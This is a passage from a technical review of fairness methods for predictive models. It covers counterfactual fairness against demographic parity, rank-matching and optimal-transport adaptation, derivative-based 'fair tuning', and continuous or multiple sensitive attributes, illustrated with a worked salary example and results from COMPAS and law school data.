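Ŷ_α = √α × Ŷ₀ + (1 − √α) × Ŷ_fair.

Keeping 25% gives the unconstrained predictions a weight of √0.25 = 0.5, so they are mixed equally with the fair predictions. In the earlier example, the men's predictions become 37.5, 47.5 and 57.5 and the women's become 32.5, 42.5 and 52.5. The mean squared change from the original predictions is 6.25, a quarter of the change under full fairness.

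Halving the gap between men and women of equal rank, from 10,000 to 5,000 a year, reduces the measured unfairness by 75% for a quarter of the full loss in accuracy. These figures look so favorable because both measures are squared, but a woman still loses 5,000 a year compared with a man of equal rank.

Generali Lince and colleagues also give a formula for choosing α to keep unfairness within a fixed budget. It relies on the same proven limit, so with the constants used above it would give α = 0 for any sample below about 2.6 million people. It is more practical to plot error against unfairness for several values of α, as they do in their experiments.

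### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

If aligning distributions can achieve counterfactual fairness, the causal model may not be needed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that it mostly isn't. The paper first shows that a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity, since it depends on latent variables that are independent of A. For the converse, it takes any prediction that satisfies demographic parity and uses the prediction itself as the latent variable. Changing A then doesn't change the prediction, so the prediction is counterfactually fair in that model.

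Rosenblatt and Witter also tested rank matching on the law school data, with four groups formed from race and gender. Level 2 had an error of 0.936. Matching ranks within the whole group had an error of 0.921, with no sign of a difference between the groups. Level 3, which uses residuals, was more accurate at 0.908 but clearly failed the test for parity. Rank matching also keeps people within a group in the order that the original model gave them, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider important for trust, while levels 2 and 3 reshuffled them. However, this also preserves any mistakes in how the original model orders people within a group.

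Silva, in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Counterfactual fairness implies parity only if the prediction uses nothing that is associated with A for reasons other than A's causal effect. In the company where birthplace shapes both religion and experience, a prediction from experience breaks this condition. Without such confounding, counterfactual fairness does imply parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for the Berkeley case and adds that parity there is subject to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. The Berkeley model in which the whole gap comes from the choice of department fails both criteria.

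Silva's main objection is to the converse claim, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. In the pay company, the prediction 35 + 3 × (experience minus the group's average) satisfies demographic parity. It is also counterfactually fair if each person would have the same U as a man and as a woman. But if men's and women's careers reward different talents, the two values of U may only be correlated, with correlation ρ. A woman whose experience is 1.5 points above the women's average gets a prediction of 39.5. As a man, she would get 39.5 if ρ = 1, about 37.3 on average if ρ = 0.5, and 35 on average if ρ = 0. The payroll data would be the same in all three cases. Even an experiment that assigned A at random could not reveal ρ, because of the fundamental problem of causal inference.

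Silva concludes that demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, and that Rosenblatt and Witter mistake a mathematical construct for a real cause. This seems right. Rosenblatt and Witter are open about choosing the causal model themselves, but a company that wants to know how its staff would have fared with a different sensitive attribute needs a model of the real causes.

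Under the assumptions of the 2026 result, counterfactual fairness is parity at every level of ability, which is stricter than overall parity. Using this criterion still requires causal assumptions about what ability is and how to recover it.

Drawing new luck for the counterfactual is also a choice, and it makes the criterion easier to meet. Generali Lince and colleagues compared their method with a rival that keeps each student's luck when race changes. On the rival's measure of how far individual predictions shift, their method scored 0.148, slightly worse than the unconstrained model's 0.136. The rival scored zero, with a somewhat larger prediction error. The comparison is not entirely fair to their method, because the rival's estimates of ability violated one of its assumptions. Still, a person who asks "what would I have been offered?" probably has their own luck in mind, and can't get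 that answer from parity at equal ability.

### Transport along a causal diagram

An analyst can also align the features before fitting a model, following the causal diagram from A downwards. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, give the example of a lender who predicts repayment from education and salary. Gender influences both, and education influences salary. With men as the baseline, the method changes each woman's data in two steps:

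1. A woman with more education than 60% of women gets the education of a man who has more than 60% of men.
2. The method finds her salary rank among women with her original education. She then gets the salary at that rank among men with her new education.

The software, the R package fairadapt, estimates the ranks with random forests. In the pay company example, with women as the baseline, it would subtract 2 from every man's experience, leaving U.

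The analyst can exempt a mediator if A's influence on it is acceptable. Plečko and Meinshausen call this a resolving variable and note that whether a feature qualifies depends on the setting. Physical strength might qualify in hiring for manual work, for example, but not in admission to an athletics programme. But if the pay company exempts experience and leaves actual pay unchanged, a regression of pay on experience gives the unaware model, 31 + 4M, again. To avoid this, the company can adapt the outcome as well by moving each man's pay to the same rank among women with his experience. This lowers his pay by 4, and the regression then gives 30 + 3M.

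The method assumes that people would keep their rank if A changed, which is Silva's ρ = 1. Plečko and Meinshausen agree that nobody can test this. They prove that even if it is false, the predictions satisfy demographic parity as long as no mediator is exempt, nothing in the diagram causes A, and there are no hidden confounders. An analyst can therefore claim parity under fairly modest assumptions, but can claim counterfactual fairness only by assuming that people would keep their rank.

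In Plečko and Meinshausen's case study of the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the baseline, the method changed one non-white man's 17 prior offences to 13. It changed another man's 20 to 11, fewer than the first man's, because it had first reduced his juvenile felonies from two to zero and then looked up his rank among white defendants with none. In the Adult data, gender was associated with age and race, which was inconsistent with their proposed diagram. They attributed this to how the sample was drawn and dropped some records to restore the balance.

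*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) derives nearly the same procedure from optimal transport. It also shows how much the direction of an arrow in the graph can change a counterfactual score. One simulated person in group 0 had a score of 18.2%. Their counterfactual score in group 1 was 61.4% if the first feature influenced the second, and 56.3% if the second influenced the first.

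On law school data, the choice of procedure made little difference. Fernandes Machado and colleagues predicted whether a student's first-year grade would be above the median, and compared Black students' scores with those of their counterfactual white versions. When the model used race, the average score rose by 38 percentage points with fairadapt and 37 with sequential transport. When the model left race out, it rose by 19 and 18 points. Transporting both grades at once, without a diagram, gave almost the same results. The researchers use their procedure only to measure unfairness, and leave using it to fit fair models to later work.

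### Mediators without a natural order

Rank matching needs values that can be put in order and that few people share. A yes-or-no mediator doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose 50% of the baseline group and 40% of the other group have a professional certificate. To align the groups, Plečko and Meinshausen treat a random sixth of the people without a certificate in the second group as if they had one. These people make up 10% of the second group, so its share rises to 50%. Because the choice is random, two people with identical records can get different predictions.

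Regression, unlike classification, can average over the lottery. If a certificate adds 6 to predicted pay, everyone without one in the second group gets an extra 1, which makes the average added amount 3 in both groups. But the full distributions differ, because the added amount is 0 or 6 in the baseline group and 1 or 6 in the second. A later cut-off at 0.5 would select everyone in the second group and half of the baseline group. The company has to choose between using a lottery, which gives full parity, and treating people equally, which gives parity only on average.

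Categories such as occupation or neighbourhood have no order. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest ordering them by their average outcome in the baseline group, or treating every change of category as equally large, which can leave several equally good solutions. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, avoid ordering the categories. They predict each person's category from the other features and replace it with the predicted probabilities. They then transport these probabilities from one group to the other, either by converting them to ordinary coordinates and assuming a normal distribution or by using a cost function designed for probabilities. If a category is needed at the end, they choose the most probable one.

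One example is the purpose of a loan in the German Credit data, which can be cars, equipment or other. One model turned an equipment loan into probabilities of 9% for cars, 76% for equipment and 15% for other. But the method depends heavily on that model. A simpler model gave a car loan 41% for cars and 42% for equipment, so converting those probabilities back to a category would make it an equipment loan even before any transport. A regression can avoid converting back by using the probabilities as inputs.

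### Several sensitive features at once

Protecting race and sex separately doesn't protect their combinations. Suppose a model predicts 50 for white men and Black women and 30 for white women and Black men, and the four groups are equally large. Men and women then have the same distribution of predictions, and so do Black and white people, but the predictions for white men and white women differ by 20. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (Liu, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) uses the established term "fairness gerrymandering" for this problem. Parity across all the combinations guarantees parity for each feature alone.

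Methods that align groups can handle several sensitive features by treating each combination of their values as its own category, as Rosenblatt and Witter did with race and gender. Generali Lince and colleagues tested three, five and ten groups on synthetic data and brought unfairness close to zero each time. The test was easy in that group membership shifted everyone's feature by a constant, so ranking within the whole group would in principle give the same correction. The two methods had identical scores with five and ten groups.

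The number of combinations grows quickly as sensitive features are added. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, and dividing ability into 20 intervals makes 800 cells. A sample of 8,000 would average ten people per cell, which is the minimum given earlier, but real populations are spread far less evenly. With a smoothness constant of 1, the paper's rule would reduce the number of intervals to four. A combination that makes up 0.1% of the sample would still average only two people per interval.

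Each remedy has a drawback. Merging small groups can hide opposite effects, and wider intervals compare people of less similar ability. An analyst could instead estimate the averages for rare combinations with a regression that also uses information from larger groups, as Rehill's nuisance models do, and match ranks only where there are enough people. An average from eight people is more reliable than a ranking of two, though this approach would leave differences in spread uncorrected for the rarest groups.

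Age bands also put people on either side of a boundary into different groups and lose the order of the bands. Liu and colleagues avoid cells by computing a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the predictions depend on all the sensitive features together, whether categorical or continuous. They add this score as a penalty when fitting the model. The score involves no causal model. It can hold the actual outcome fixed, so that it compares only people with similar outcomes. Holding estimated ability fixed instead would bring it close to the criterion of Generali Lince and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues did not test that version.

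## Handling continuous sensitive features

Rank matching compares groups, so it doesn't apply directly to a continuous feature such as age. An analyst can either cut age into bands and treat each band as a category, or describe how a prediction changes as age changes. Edström and colleagues take the second approach, using derivatives instead of contrasts.

In the company pay example, A is now the number of decades past age 25. The equations are still M = 2A + U and Y = 30 + 3M + 4A + noise. A typical 25-year-old earns 30, and a typical 45-year-old earns 50.

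### Too many pairs of ages

Edström and colleagues point out that the computation grows with the square of the number of values the sensitive feature takes. A company whose staff are aged 18 to 67 has 50 ages, which make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If it records age in months, it has 600 ages and 179,700 pairs. They also note that causal predictive parity needs a separate set of contrasts for every permitted path.

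Checking the 49 neighbouring pairs is enough only if each contrast holds for every person. In that case, if nobody's prediction changes between 40 and 41, or between 41 and 42, then nobody's changes between 40 and 42 either. But Plečko and Bareinboim average their contrasts over people of one particular age, so the contrast between 40 and 41 and the contrast between 41 and 42 concern different people and can't be added to get the contrast between 40 and 42.

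### What age bands lose

Many methods still handle continuous sensitive features by dividing them into bands. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026), which deals with insurance pricing, assumes that the sensitive feature is categorical and suggests grouping continuous ones. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* also accepts only discrete groups. It divides ability into intervals but not the sensitive feature A, so a company that wanted to protect age would have to divide age into intervals too.

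Suppose the pay company uses Rehill's residual method but replaces age with ten-year bands (25 to 34, 35 to 44 and so on), and ages are spread evenly within each band. Subtracting the band averages does not remove the influence of age within a band, and the slope on the residual of experience is 3.5 instead of 3. The predicted salary then rises by 7 over the ten years of a band and falls by 7 at the start of the next, so an employee loses 7,000 a year in predicted pay by turning 35. An auditor who compares bands will not detect this because every band has the same average prediction.

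One-year bands would reduce the birthday loss to about 600, but each would contain only a tenth as many people. Liu and colleagues call these problems threshold effects and data sparsity.

*Fair Forests* (2017) describes decision trees trained to avoid discriminating between people below and above the age of 25. The trees could still discriminate among people aged 21 to 24 or 26 to 30, and this discrimination carried over to new data. Protecting age as a continuous feature gave better results at the cut-off of 25 and at every other possible cut-off.

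If an analyst has to use bands, their boundaries need not be round numbers. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) presents a method for finding connected groups within which the level of discrimination is about the same. This avoids averaging a badly treated group with a well-treated one. The paper applies the method to skin tone in face analysis, with yes-or-no outcomes. In the pay company, however, discrimination rises steadily with age, so there are no natural boundaries to find.

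### Parity in derivatives

A derivative is the limit of a contrast between neighbouring values divided by the distance between them. In the pay equation, pay rises by 4 per decade of age when experience is held fixed, which is the direct derivative. By the chain rule, the indirect derivative is the product of the derivatives along the arrows of the indirect path. Experience rises by 2 points per decade of age and pay rises by 3 per point of experience, so the indirect derivative is 2 × 3 = 6 per decade. The total effect is the sum of the two derivatives, 4 + 6 = 10 per decade.

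Edström and colleagues define statistical parity in derivatives along a forbidden path as the condition that this product is zero:

(∂V₂/∂A) × (∂V₃/∂V₂) × … × (∂Ŷ/∂V_k) = 0,

where V₂ to V_k are the variables between A and Ŷ. The condition must hold at every value of A and of the background variables. It therefore rules out the pattern that the averaged constraint of Nabi and Benkeser let through, in which predicted pay rises until 45 and then falls symmetrically, because the slopes at 35 and 55 are not zero.

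Predictive parity in derivatives applies to permitted paths. For each arrow along the path, the derivative in the prediction model must equal the derivative in the data:

∂E[Ṽ_k | parents] / ∂Ṽ_{k−1} = ∂E[V_k | parents] / ∂V_{k−1}

V_k is a variable on the path, Ṽ_k is its counterpart in the prediction model, and a variable's "parents" are the variables with arrows into it. The two sides must match at every combination of the parents' values. Matching only the product of the effects along the path isn't enough. If experience rises by 3 per decade in the model and pay rises by 2 per point of experience, the product is still 6, but both effects are wrong. Usually the analyst predicts only Y and takes experience as it is, so only the last arrow needs checking. In the pay company, the prediction must rise by 3 per point of experience.

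If the company forbids the direct path and permits the path through experience, the prediction has to be 3M plus a constant. Derivatives don't determine the constant, so the company can choose it to keep average pay unchanged, as it did with 32 + 3M when A had two values.

Edström and colleagues prove that statistical parity in derivatives along every path from A to Ŷ makes the direct and indirect contrasts zero for any two values of A. This parity doesn't constrain the spurious effect, which involves no path leading out of A. They also prove that predictive parity in derivatives makes the contrasts in Ŷ equal the corresponding contrasts in Y, provided there are no hidden confounders and the analyst generates only Ŷ.

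The definition of predictive parity does not require that condition, which is both convenient and a weakness. Suppose unrecorded motivation raises both experience and pay, so that the slope in the data is 3.5 although a point of experience adds only 3. A prediction with a slope of 3.5 satisfies the definition and reproduces the association, but whether it also reproduces a causal influence depends on the diagram.

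### When both parities can hold

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a point of experience pays 3 for a 25-year-old and 5 for a 35-year-old. A prediction with no direct effect of age must treat two people with the same experience alike, so it can't reward experience at both rates. Edström and colleagues show that such interactions are the only obstacle. A prediction with no direct effect of A and the right derivative for M exists if and only if

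∂²E[Y | parents] / ∂M∂A = 0,

meaning that the slope of pay in experience is the same at every age.

If a fair prediction exists, then by statistical parity it doesn't change with A when M stays fixed, so its slope in M is the same at every age. By predictive parity, that slope equals the slope in the data, so the slope in the data must also be the same at every age.

For the converse, assume that the slope in the data doesn't depend on age. Then expected pay splits into two terms:

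E[Y | parents] = g(M, Z) + h(A, Z),

where Z stands for any other causes of Y. Replacing A with a fixed value c gives g(M, Z) + h(c, Z). This doesn't change with A, and it has the same slope in M as the data.

This is close to the additive separability that Rehill assumes. The theorem concerns one permitted input at a time, so A can still interact with Z. But if the path from Z to Y is also permitted, A can't interact with Z either. When the analyst permits every ordinary feature, the condition becomes additive separability between A and all of them. A company with this aim therefore needs separability, because no algorithm can achieve both parities without it.

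The condition allows nonlinear relationships. If pay is 30 + M² + 4A, the fair prediction is M² plus a constant. This is an advantage over predicting the residual of pay from the residual of experience, which failed for the same equation.

### Fair tuning

Edström and colleagues call their algorithm fair tuning. It uses neural networks and needs a causal diagram but no structural equations.

1. Fit an unconstrained network, Ŷ₀, that predicts Y from all its direct causes, including A.
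2. Copy its parameters into a second network, Ŷ.
3. Mark the forbidden and permitted paths in the diagram and build the loss below from them.
4. Adjust the second network to minimise the loss.

For one forbidden input A and one permitted input M, with squared error, the loss is

E[(Ŷ − Ŷ₀)²] + λ_S × E|∂Ŷ/∂A| + λ_P × E|∂Ŷ/∂M − ∂Ŷ₀/∂M|.

The first term keeps the new predictions close to the old ones, the second penalises the direct influence of A, and the third penalises changes in the slope on M. The weights λ_S and λ_P determine which parity takes priority when both can't hold. Because the penalties use absolute values, a positive slope at one age can't cancel a negative slope at another.

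The target in the first term is the first network's output rather than actual pay. This guards against overfitting and lets the analyst use all the data for tuning, but any errors in the first network's slopes carry over to the tuned network. Edström and colleagues therefore recommend cross-validation or cross-fitting in step 1. They also recommend a smooth activation function, because training has to differentiate the derivatives again. Each training step takes longer than in ordinary training, but the time grows in the same way with the size of the data and the network.

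In the pay company example, we can minimise the loss by hand if we consider only linear predictions and assume age has a standard deviation of one decade. The first network predicts 30 + 3M + 4A.

| λ_S | λ_P | Weight on age | Weight on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 16 | 0 | 3 |

Without the third term, experience becomes a proxy for age, as it does under unawareness. A weight of 16 on the third term restores the correct slope exactly.

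These thresholds depend on the units. If the company measured age in years, the direct derivative would be 0.4 instead of 4, and λ_S would have to be 80 instead of 8 to bring it to zero with the slope on experience held at 3. An analyst who protects several features at once should therefore put them on comparable scales, or the penalty will fall mainly on whichever feature is measured in the largest units.

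### The linear simulation

Edström and colleagues tested fair tuning on two invented data sets. In both, an unobserved variable C makes A and another feature, Z, move together:

A = C + U_A

Z = C + U_Z

M = A + U

C, U_A, U_Z and U are independent normal variables with variance 1. In the linear setting, Y = −A + Z + M + noise. Only the direct path from A to Y is forbidden. There is no interaction, so by the theorem, a fair prediction exists, and it is Z + M.

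They compared fair tuning with two alternatives. One drops the third term of the loss, so it penalises only the direct influence of A. The other, a simple form of averaging over the sensitive feature, gives everyone the average value of A. They generated 500 replicates of 1,000 training and 1,000 test cases at each of six noise levels, with variances from 0 to 25. They set λ_S and λ_P to 0.5, 1, 10 or 100 times the noise variance. In the noise-free case this makes all the weights zero, so tuning has no effect.

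The linear case is easy to work out by hand. A model denied A will replace it with the best guess from M and Z. We have Var(M) = 3, Var(Z) = 2, Cov(M, Z) = 1, Cov(A, M) = 2 and Cov(A, Z) = 1. The weights m and z in the best guess of A therefore satisfy

3m + z = 2

m + 2z = 1,

which gives m = 0.6 and z = 0.2. Putting 0.6M + 0.2Z in place of A turns −A + Z + M into

Ŷ = 0.4M + 0.8Z.

The direct influence of A has gone, but the weights on M and Z have absorbed much of it.

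| Prediction | Weight on A | Weight on M | Weight on Z | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A denied | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both parities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the simulation, the network penalised only for the influence of A had average gradients of about 0.5 for both M and Z. The direction agrees with the calculation, but the split between M and Z doesn't, because the exact losses are 0.6 and 0.2. Tuning lasted only 20 passes through the data, so the network may not have reached the best fit.

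Fair tuning kept both gradients closer to 1 but predicted less accurately, as expected from the last column of the table. Raising the weights from 1 to 100 times the noise variance improved both parities. Averaging also did very well on both parities here, because replacing A with its mean of 0 gives exactly Z + M.

In this setting, achieving both parities moves predictions further apart across values of A. The direct effect of −1 and the indirect effect of 1 cancel, so A has no total effect on the outcome. The fair prediction drops the direct effect and keeps the indirect one, so it rises with A. If A is age, for example, an employer might discriminate against older staff by just enough to offset their greater experience. The fair prediction removes that discrimination, but an auditor who looked only at the gap between ages would conclude that the correction had introduced a bias.

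### The multiplicative simulation

The second setting has Y = A × Z × M + noise. The slope in M is A × Z, which depends on A, so no prediction can satisfy both parities. In the simulation, higher weights on both penalties improved statistical parity but not predictive parity. Edström and colleagues also tried 1,024 combinations of weights without noise. Some combinations brought both losses close to zero in the linear setting, but none did in the multiplicative setting.

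Averaging failed badly because the mean of A is 0, so the product is 0 and everyone gets the same prediction. The mean squared error is then 54, not counting the noise.

The heavily penalised network without the third term also predicted poorly, which Edström and colleagues attribute to the strong constraint. But the constraint can't fully explain a large loss, because the best prediction from M and Z alone, M × Z × (0.6M + 0.2Z), has no direct effect of A and adds only 4.8 to the error. A much larger error probably comes from problems with the optimisation.

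### Age, race and sex in the COMPAS data

Edström and colleagues also predicted re-offending within two years for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS records, with age as a continuous feature. They forbade the direct effects of age, race and sex, and permitted all paths through prior offences and the degree of the charge. Because the outcome is yes or no, they applied the losses to the log-odds of re-offending. They set λ_S to 10 and repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples, random resamples of the original data.

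| Method | Accuracy | Remaining direct influence | Deviation on permitted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Fair tuning, λ_P = 10 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fair tuning, λ_P = 1 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Fair tuning, λ_P = 0 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Sensitive features averaged | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The last two columns are the losses for statistical and predictive parity, so lower is better. The pattern resembles the hand calculation for the pay company, where a weight of 1 on the third term hardly protected the slope on experience and a weight of 10 did much better. Here, at λ_P = 10, a tenth of the original direct influence remains, but the permitted paths are distorted much less. Given the bootstrap intervals, the accuracies of the four fair models are too close to favour any of them.

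The last column measures deviation from the unconstrained network, so that network scores zero. Nobody knows the true derivatives for real defendants. If policing made prior offences a misleading sign of re-offending for some groups, the unconstrained network would have learned that distortion, and predictive parity would preserve it.

### What the guarantee means for binary features

Race and sex take only two values in these data, and nobody has a sex of 0.5. Edström and colleagues still computed derivatives, at 0 and at 1, since a neural network is a continuous function that also accepts the values in between. But a curve can be flat at both ends and rise in the middle. In the original pay company, with A equal to 0 or 1, take

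Ŷ = 30 + 3M + 4(3A² − 2A³).

The derivative of the prediction with respect to A is 24A(1 − A), which is zero at A = 0 and A = 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 still raises the prediction by 4, the whole direct effect.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the COMPAS data. With λ_P = 10, the derivative loss for sex was 0.01, but switching a defendant's sex changed the log-odds by 0.11 on average. In some bootstrap samples the change reached 0.38, which is also the average for the unconstrained network. For race, the figures were 0.02 and 0.08. With λ_P at 0 or 1, both measures were zero. Edström and colleagues conclude that derivative fairness may produce contrast fairness in practice but doesn't in general, and they recommend putting contrasts directly into the loss for binary features. A company that protects both age and sex can use a derivative for age and a contrast for sex.

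The definitions also assume smooth models. A decision tree that adds 5,000 to predicted pay from the age of 40 has a derivative of zero at every age except 40, where the derivative is undefined, so a derivative check would pass the tree despite the jump. The same applies to random forests, so this kind of guarantee means little for the tree-based models that Rehill uses.

### Forbidden paths through mediators

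Fair tuning as described handles forbidden direct effects. If the company also forbids the path through experience, it could make the prediction ignore experience altogether. Alternatively, it could use Edström and colleagues' sequential predictor, which first generates a version of the mediator without A's influence and then predicts the outcome from that version.

In their example, A and Z both influence M, and M and Z interact in Y:

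M = aA + bZ + U

Y = cA + dMZ + noise

The paths A → Y and A → M → Y are forbidden, while the paths from Z are permitted. The theorem rules out a fair prediction from M and Z directly, because a forbidden input (M) interacts with a permitted one (Z). However, A and Z don't interact in the equation for M, so the analyst can break the forbidden path there:

M̂ = bZ

Ŷ = dM̂Z.

A has no influence on M̂ and therefore none on Ŷ, while Z keeps its proper influence at each step.

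An analyst who doesn't know b can't estimate it by regressing M on Z alone. Suppose experience is M = 2A + Z + U, where A is age and Z is training. Older staff have had more training, with A and Z correlated as in the simulations. Regressing experience on training alone then gives a slope of 2 instead of 1, because training acts as a proxy for age. The analyst has to run fair tuning first on M, with A among the inputs, and then on Y.

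The method also discards U, the part of a person's experience that neither age nor training explains, so two people with the same training get the same prediction however much their experience differs. Edström and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs another variable to predict the mediator from. The company in the original pay example has no such variable, so M̂ and the predicted salary would be the same for everybody. The residual rule 30 + 3U works better in that example because it removes A's influence just as completely and still distinguishes between employees.

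### An adversary that guesses age

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki proposed a causal method for continuous sensitive features in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020), six years before this work, and knew of no earlier one. Their method aims for counterfactual fairness, so it removes the total effect of A without distinguishing permitted paths from forbidden ones.

Grari and colleagues' method infers a hidden variable U for each person, from which, together with the sensitive feature A, a network can reconstruct the person's features and outcome. U must be independent of A. Earlier methods checked this by comparing the distribution of U across groups, which is impossible when hardly anyone shares a value of A. Grari and colleagues instead train a second network, the adversary, to predict A from U, and train the first network to make those predictions inaccurate. When A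 is age, the adversary predicts a mean and a variance, so the method doesn't have to divide people into groups.

The method then uses U to simulate each person at other values of A, here age, and penalises the squared difference between the predictions for the real and the simulated person. It draws ages evenly from the whole range, because drawing them from the actual population would neglect rare ages. In a second version, another adversary looks for the ages at which each person's prediction changes most.

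In an invented car insurance portfolio with age as the sensitive feature, they knew the true counterfactuals and could check their results against them.

| Method | Mean squared error | Unfairness, inferred counterfactuals | Unfairness, true counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.454 | 0.249 | 1.125 |
| Ages drawn evenly | 0.572 | 0.0014 | 0.201 |
| Ages chosen by adversary | 0.568 | 0.0013 | 0.200 |

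The method removed over 99% of the unfairness when measured with the counterfactuals it inferred, but 82% when measured with the true ones. Real data provide only the first measure, which probably overstates the improvement. On US crime records, where A was the share of an ethnic group in the population, unfairness measured with inferred counterfactuals fell from 0.741 to 0.008. But adversarial training left the inferred U dependent on A, with a score of 0.53 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (strictly dependent), so the simulated counterfactuals can't have been fully accurate.

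### Methods without a causal model

In *Fairness with Continuous Optimal Transport*, Chiappa and Pacchiano (2021) enforce demographic parity in classification with discrete sensitive features. Their method compares each group's distribution of predictions with a common target distribution. "Continuous" in the title describes how the method computes the distance between two distributions, not sensitive features such as age. Chiappa and Pacchiano write that the method could be adapted to regression and to path-specific counterfactual fairness, but don't do either.

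Other methods treat A as continuous. *fairret* (2023) computes a single statistic for a feature such as age and requires it to equal the overall statistic, since there is no second group to compare it with. It adds that a yes-or-no feature can also become continuous, for instance when a company has only an estimated probability that a customer is a woman.

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, train a network to turn a person's features into a representation, a set of numbers used for later predictions. They want the representation to have the same distribution at every age. The data may include only one 43-year-old, so to estimate the distribution at 43 they also use people of other ages, giving more weight to those closer to 43. With a bandwidth of five years, for example, a 48-year-old counts 61% as much as a 43-year-old, and a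 53-year-old counts 14% as much. During training, they penalise the average distance between each age's distribution and the overall distribution.

If the distance is zero, any prediction built on the representation has the same mean at every age. This helps a company that wants to reuse the representation for several tasks. Kong and colleagues also prove that the error of their estimate doesn't grow with the number of dimensions in the representation, because the smoothing applies only to A. They handle one continuous sensitive feature at a time and leave combinations to later work.

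Their experiments give some of the clearest evidence against cutting A into bands. In 100 synthetic data sets of 100 people each, smoothing estimated the true distance more accurately than using two, three or four bands, and adding bands made the bias worse. On real data, a comparable method with bands stopped improving beyond ten bands in the Adult data, where A was age, and beyond three in the crime data, where A was the Black share of a community's population. Smoothing gave a better balance between fairness and accuracy than any number of bands they tried.

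The penalty of Liu and colleagues can handle several continuous sensitive features at once. They used it to predict crime rates, with the population shares of three ethnic groups as the sensitive features, and measured how strongly the predictions depended on those shares among communities with similar actual crime rates. The penalty reduced the joint dependence score from 0.27 to 0.11, but the mean squared error rose from 0.22 to 0.63. Two other methods had slightly larger errors and left more dependence.

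None of these non-causal methods lets an analyst permit a path. In the pay example, experience rises with age, so a representation with the same distribution at every age can't contain raw experience. It can contain U, which again gives predictions like 30 + 3U. A company that considers experience a proper basis for pay would have to use fair tuning, or estimate the slope of 3 from residuals and apply it to raw experience.

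## Extending the methods to interactions, yes-or-no outcomes and caused sensitive features

Rehill's method assumes that a sensitive feature adds a fixed amount to a numerical outcome and usually has no causes of its own. These assumptions often fail for real payrolls. Managers may reward the same ability differently in men and women, the outcome may be a promotion instead of a salary, and a feature such as marital status has causes and changes over time. Statisticians can now estimate causal effects in most of these cases, but few have used the estimates to make fair predictions.

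### Interactions and the choice of base case

Suppose the pay company, with A = 1 for men, also rewards ability more in men than in women:

Y = 30 + 3M + 4A + 2AU + noise.

Expected pay is then 30 + 3U for women and 40 + 5U for men. Suppose two employees have U of −1 and +1. With women as the base case, their predictions are 27 and 33, a difference of 6. With men as the base case, they are 35 and 45, a difference of 10. Both rules are counterfactually fair because they depend only on U, but the company has to decide whether a point of ability should add 3 or 5 to predicted pay.

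The base case can also change who ranks first. If the company pays women mostly for technical skill and men mostly for sales skill, the best technician will outrank the best salesperson under only one of the two base cases.

An analyst can avoid choosing by averaging. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a plug-in method that averages a person's predictions under each value of A, weighted by that value's probability. In the pay company this gives 35 + 4U. The method of *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* gives the same result, because each group has only one prediction at each level of ability. Rehill's residual method also gives 4U plus a constant. However, averaging favours the larger group's pay scale, so a point of ability would be worth 4.8 if men made up 90% of the staff.

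A company that wants to remove only the direct effect has a further problem. Since U = M − 2A, the pay equation can also be written as

Y = 30 + 3M + 2AM + noise.

The second equation describes a company that gives men no fixed bonus but pays them 5 per point of experience instead of 3. The payroll data would be identical under both equations. But if women became men while keeping their experience, their average pay would rise by 4 under the first equation and would not change under the second. Whichever equation is true, the existence theorem of Edström and colleagues rules out a prediction that has both no direct effect and the right slope on experience in both groups.

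### Interactive double machine learning

Rehill names two versions of double machine learning that allow interactions and could support a more general method. One is the interactive model that Chernozhukov and colleagues present in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016):

Y = g(A, X) + noise

A = m(X) + error

Here A is 0 or 1, X stands for the variables to adjust for, and g can combine A and X in any way. The aim is the average effect of A. The analyst estimates g and m with cross-fitting, computes

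g(1, X) − g(0, X) + A(Y − g(1, X)) / m(X) − (1 − A)(Y − g(0, X)) / (1 − m(X))

for each person, and takes the average. The first two terms are the effect according to the outcome model. The other two correct that model's errors, giving more weight to people whose value of A is unusual for their X.

To build a fair predictor from this, the analyst would have to replace X with features that A does not influence. Experience doesn't qualify, so the analyst must first subtract A's influence from it and use U. The analyst also needs a prediction for each person in the base case, not an average effect. With men as the base case, one could compute

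g(1, U) + A(Y − g(1, U)) / m(U)

for everyone and regress it on U. Suppose the fitted pay model for men is 40 + 4U, when the truth is 40 + 5U. Half the staff are men, so m is 1/2. The corrected value is then 40 + 6U plus noise for men and 40 + 4U for women, which averages to the correct 40 + 5U at each level of ability.

This correction does not address errors in U, which directly affect the predictions, as they do in Rehill's method. Ahrens and colleagues list work on "generated regressors" (inputs that are themselves estimates) among recent extensions of double machine learning. That work may supply the missing theory, but nobody seems to have combined these pieces into a fair regression method.

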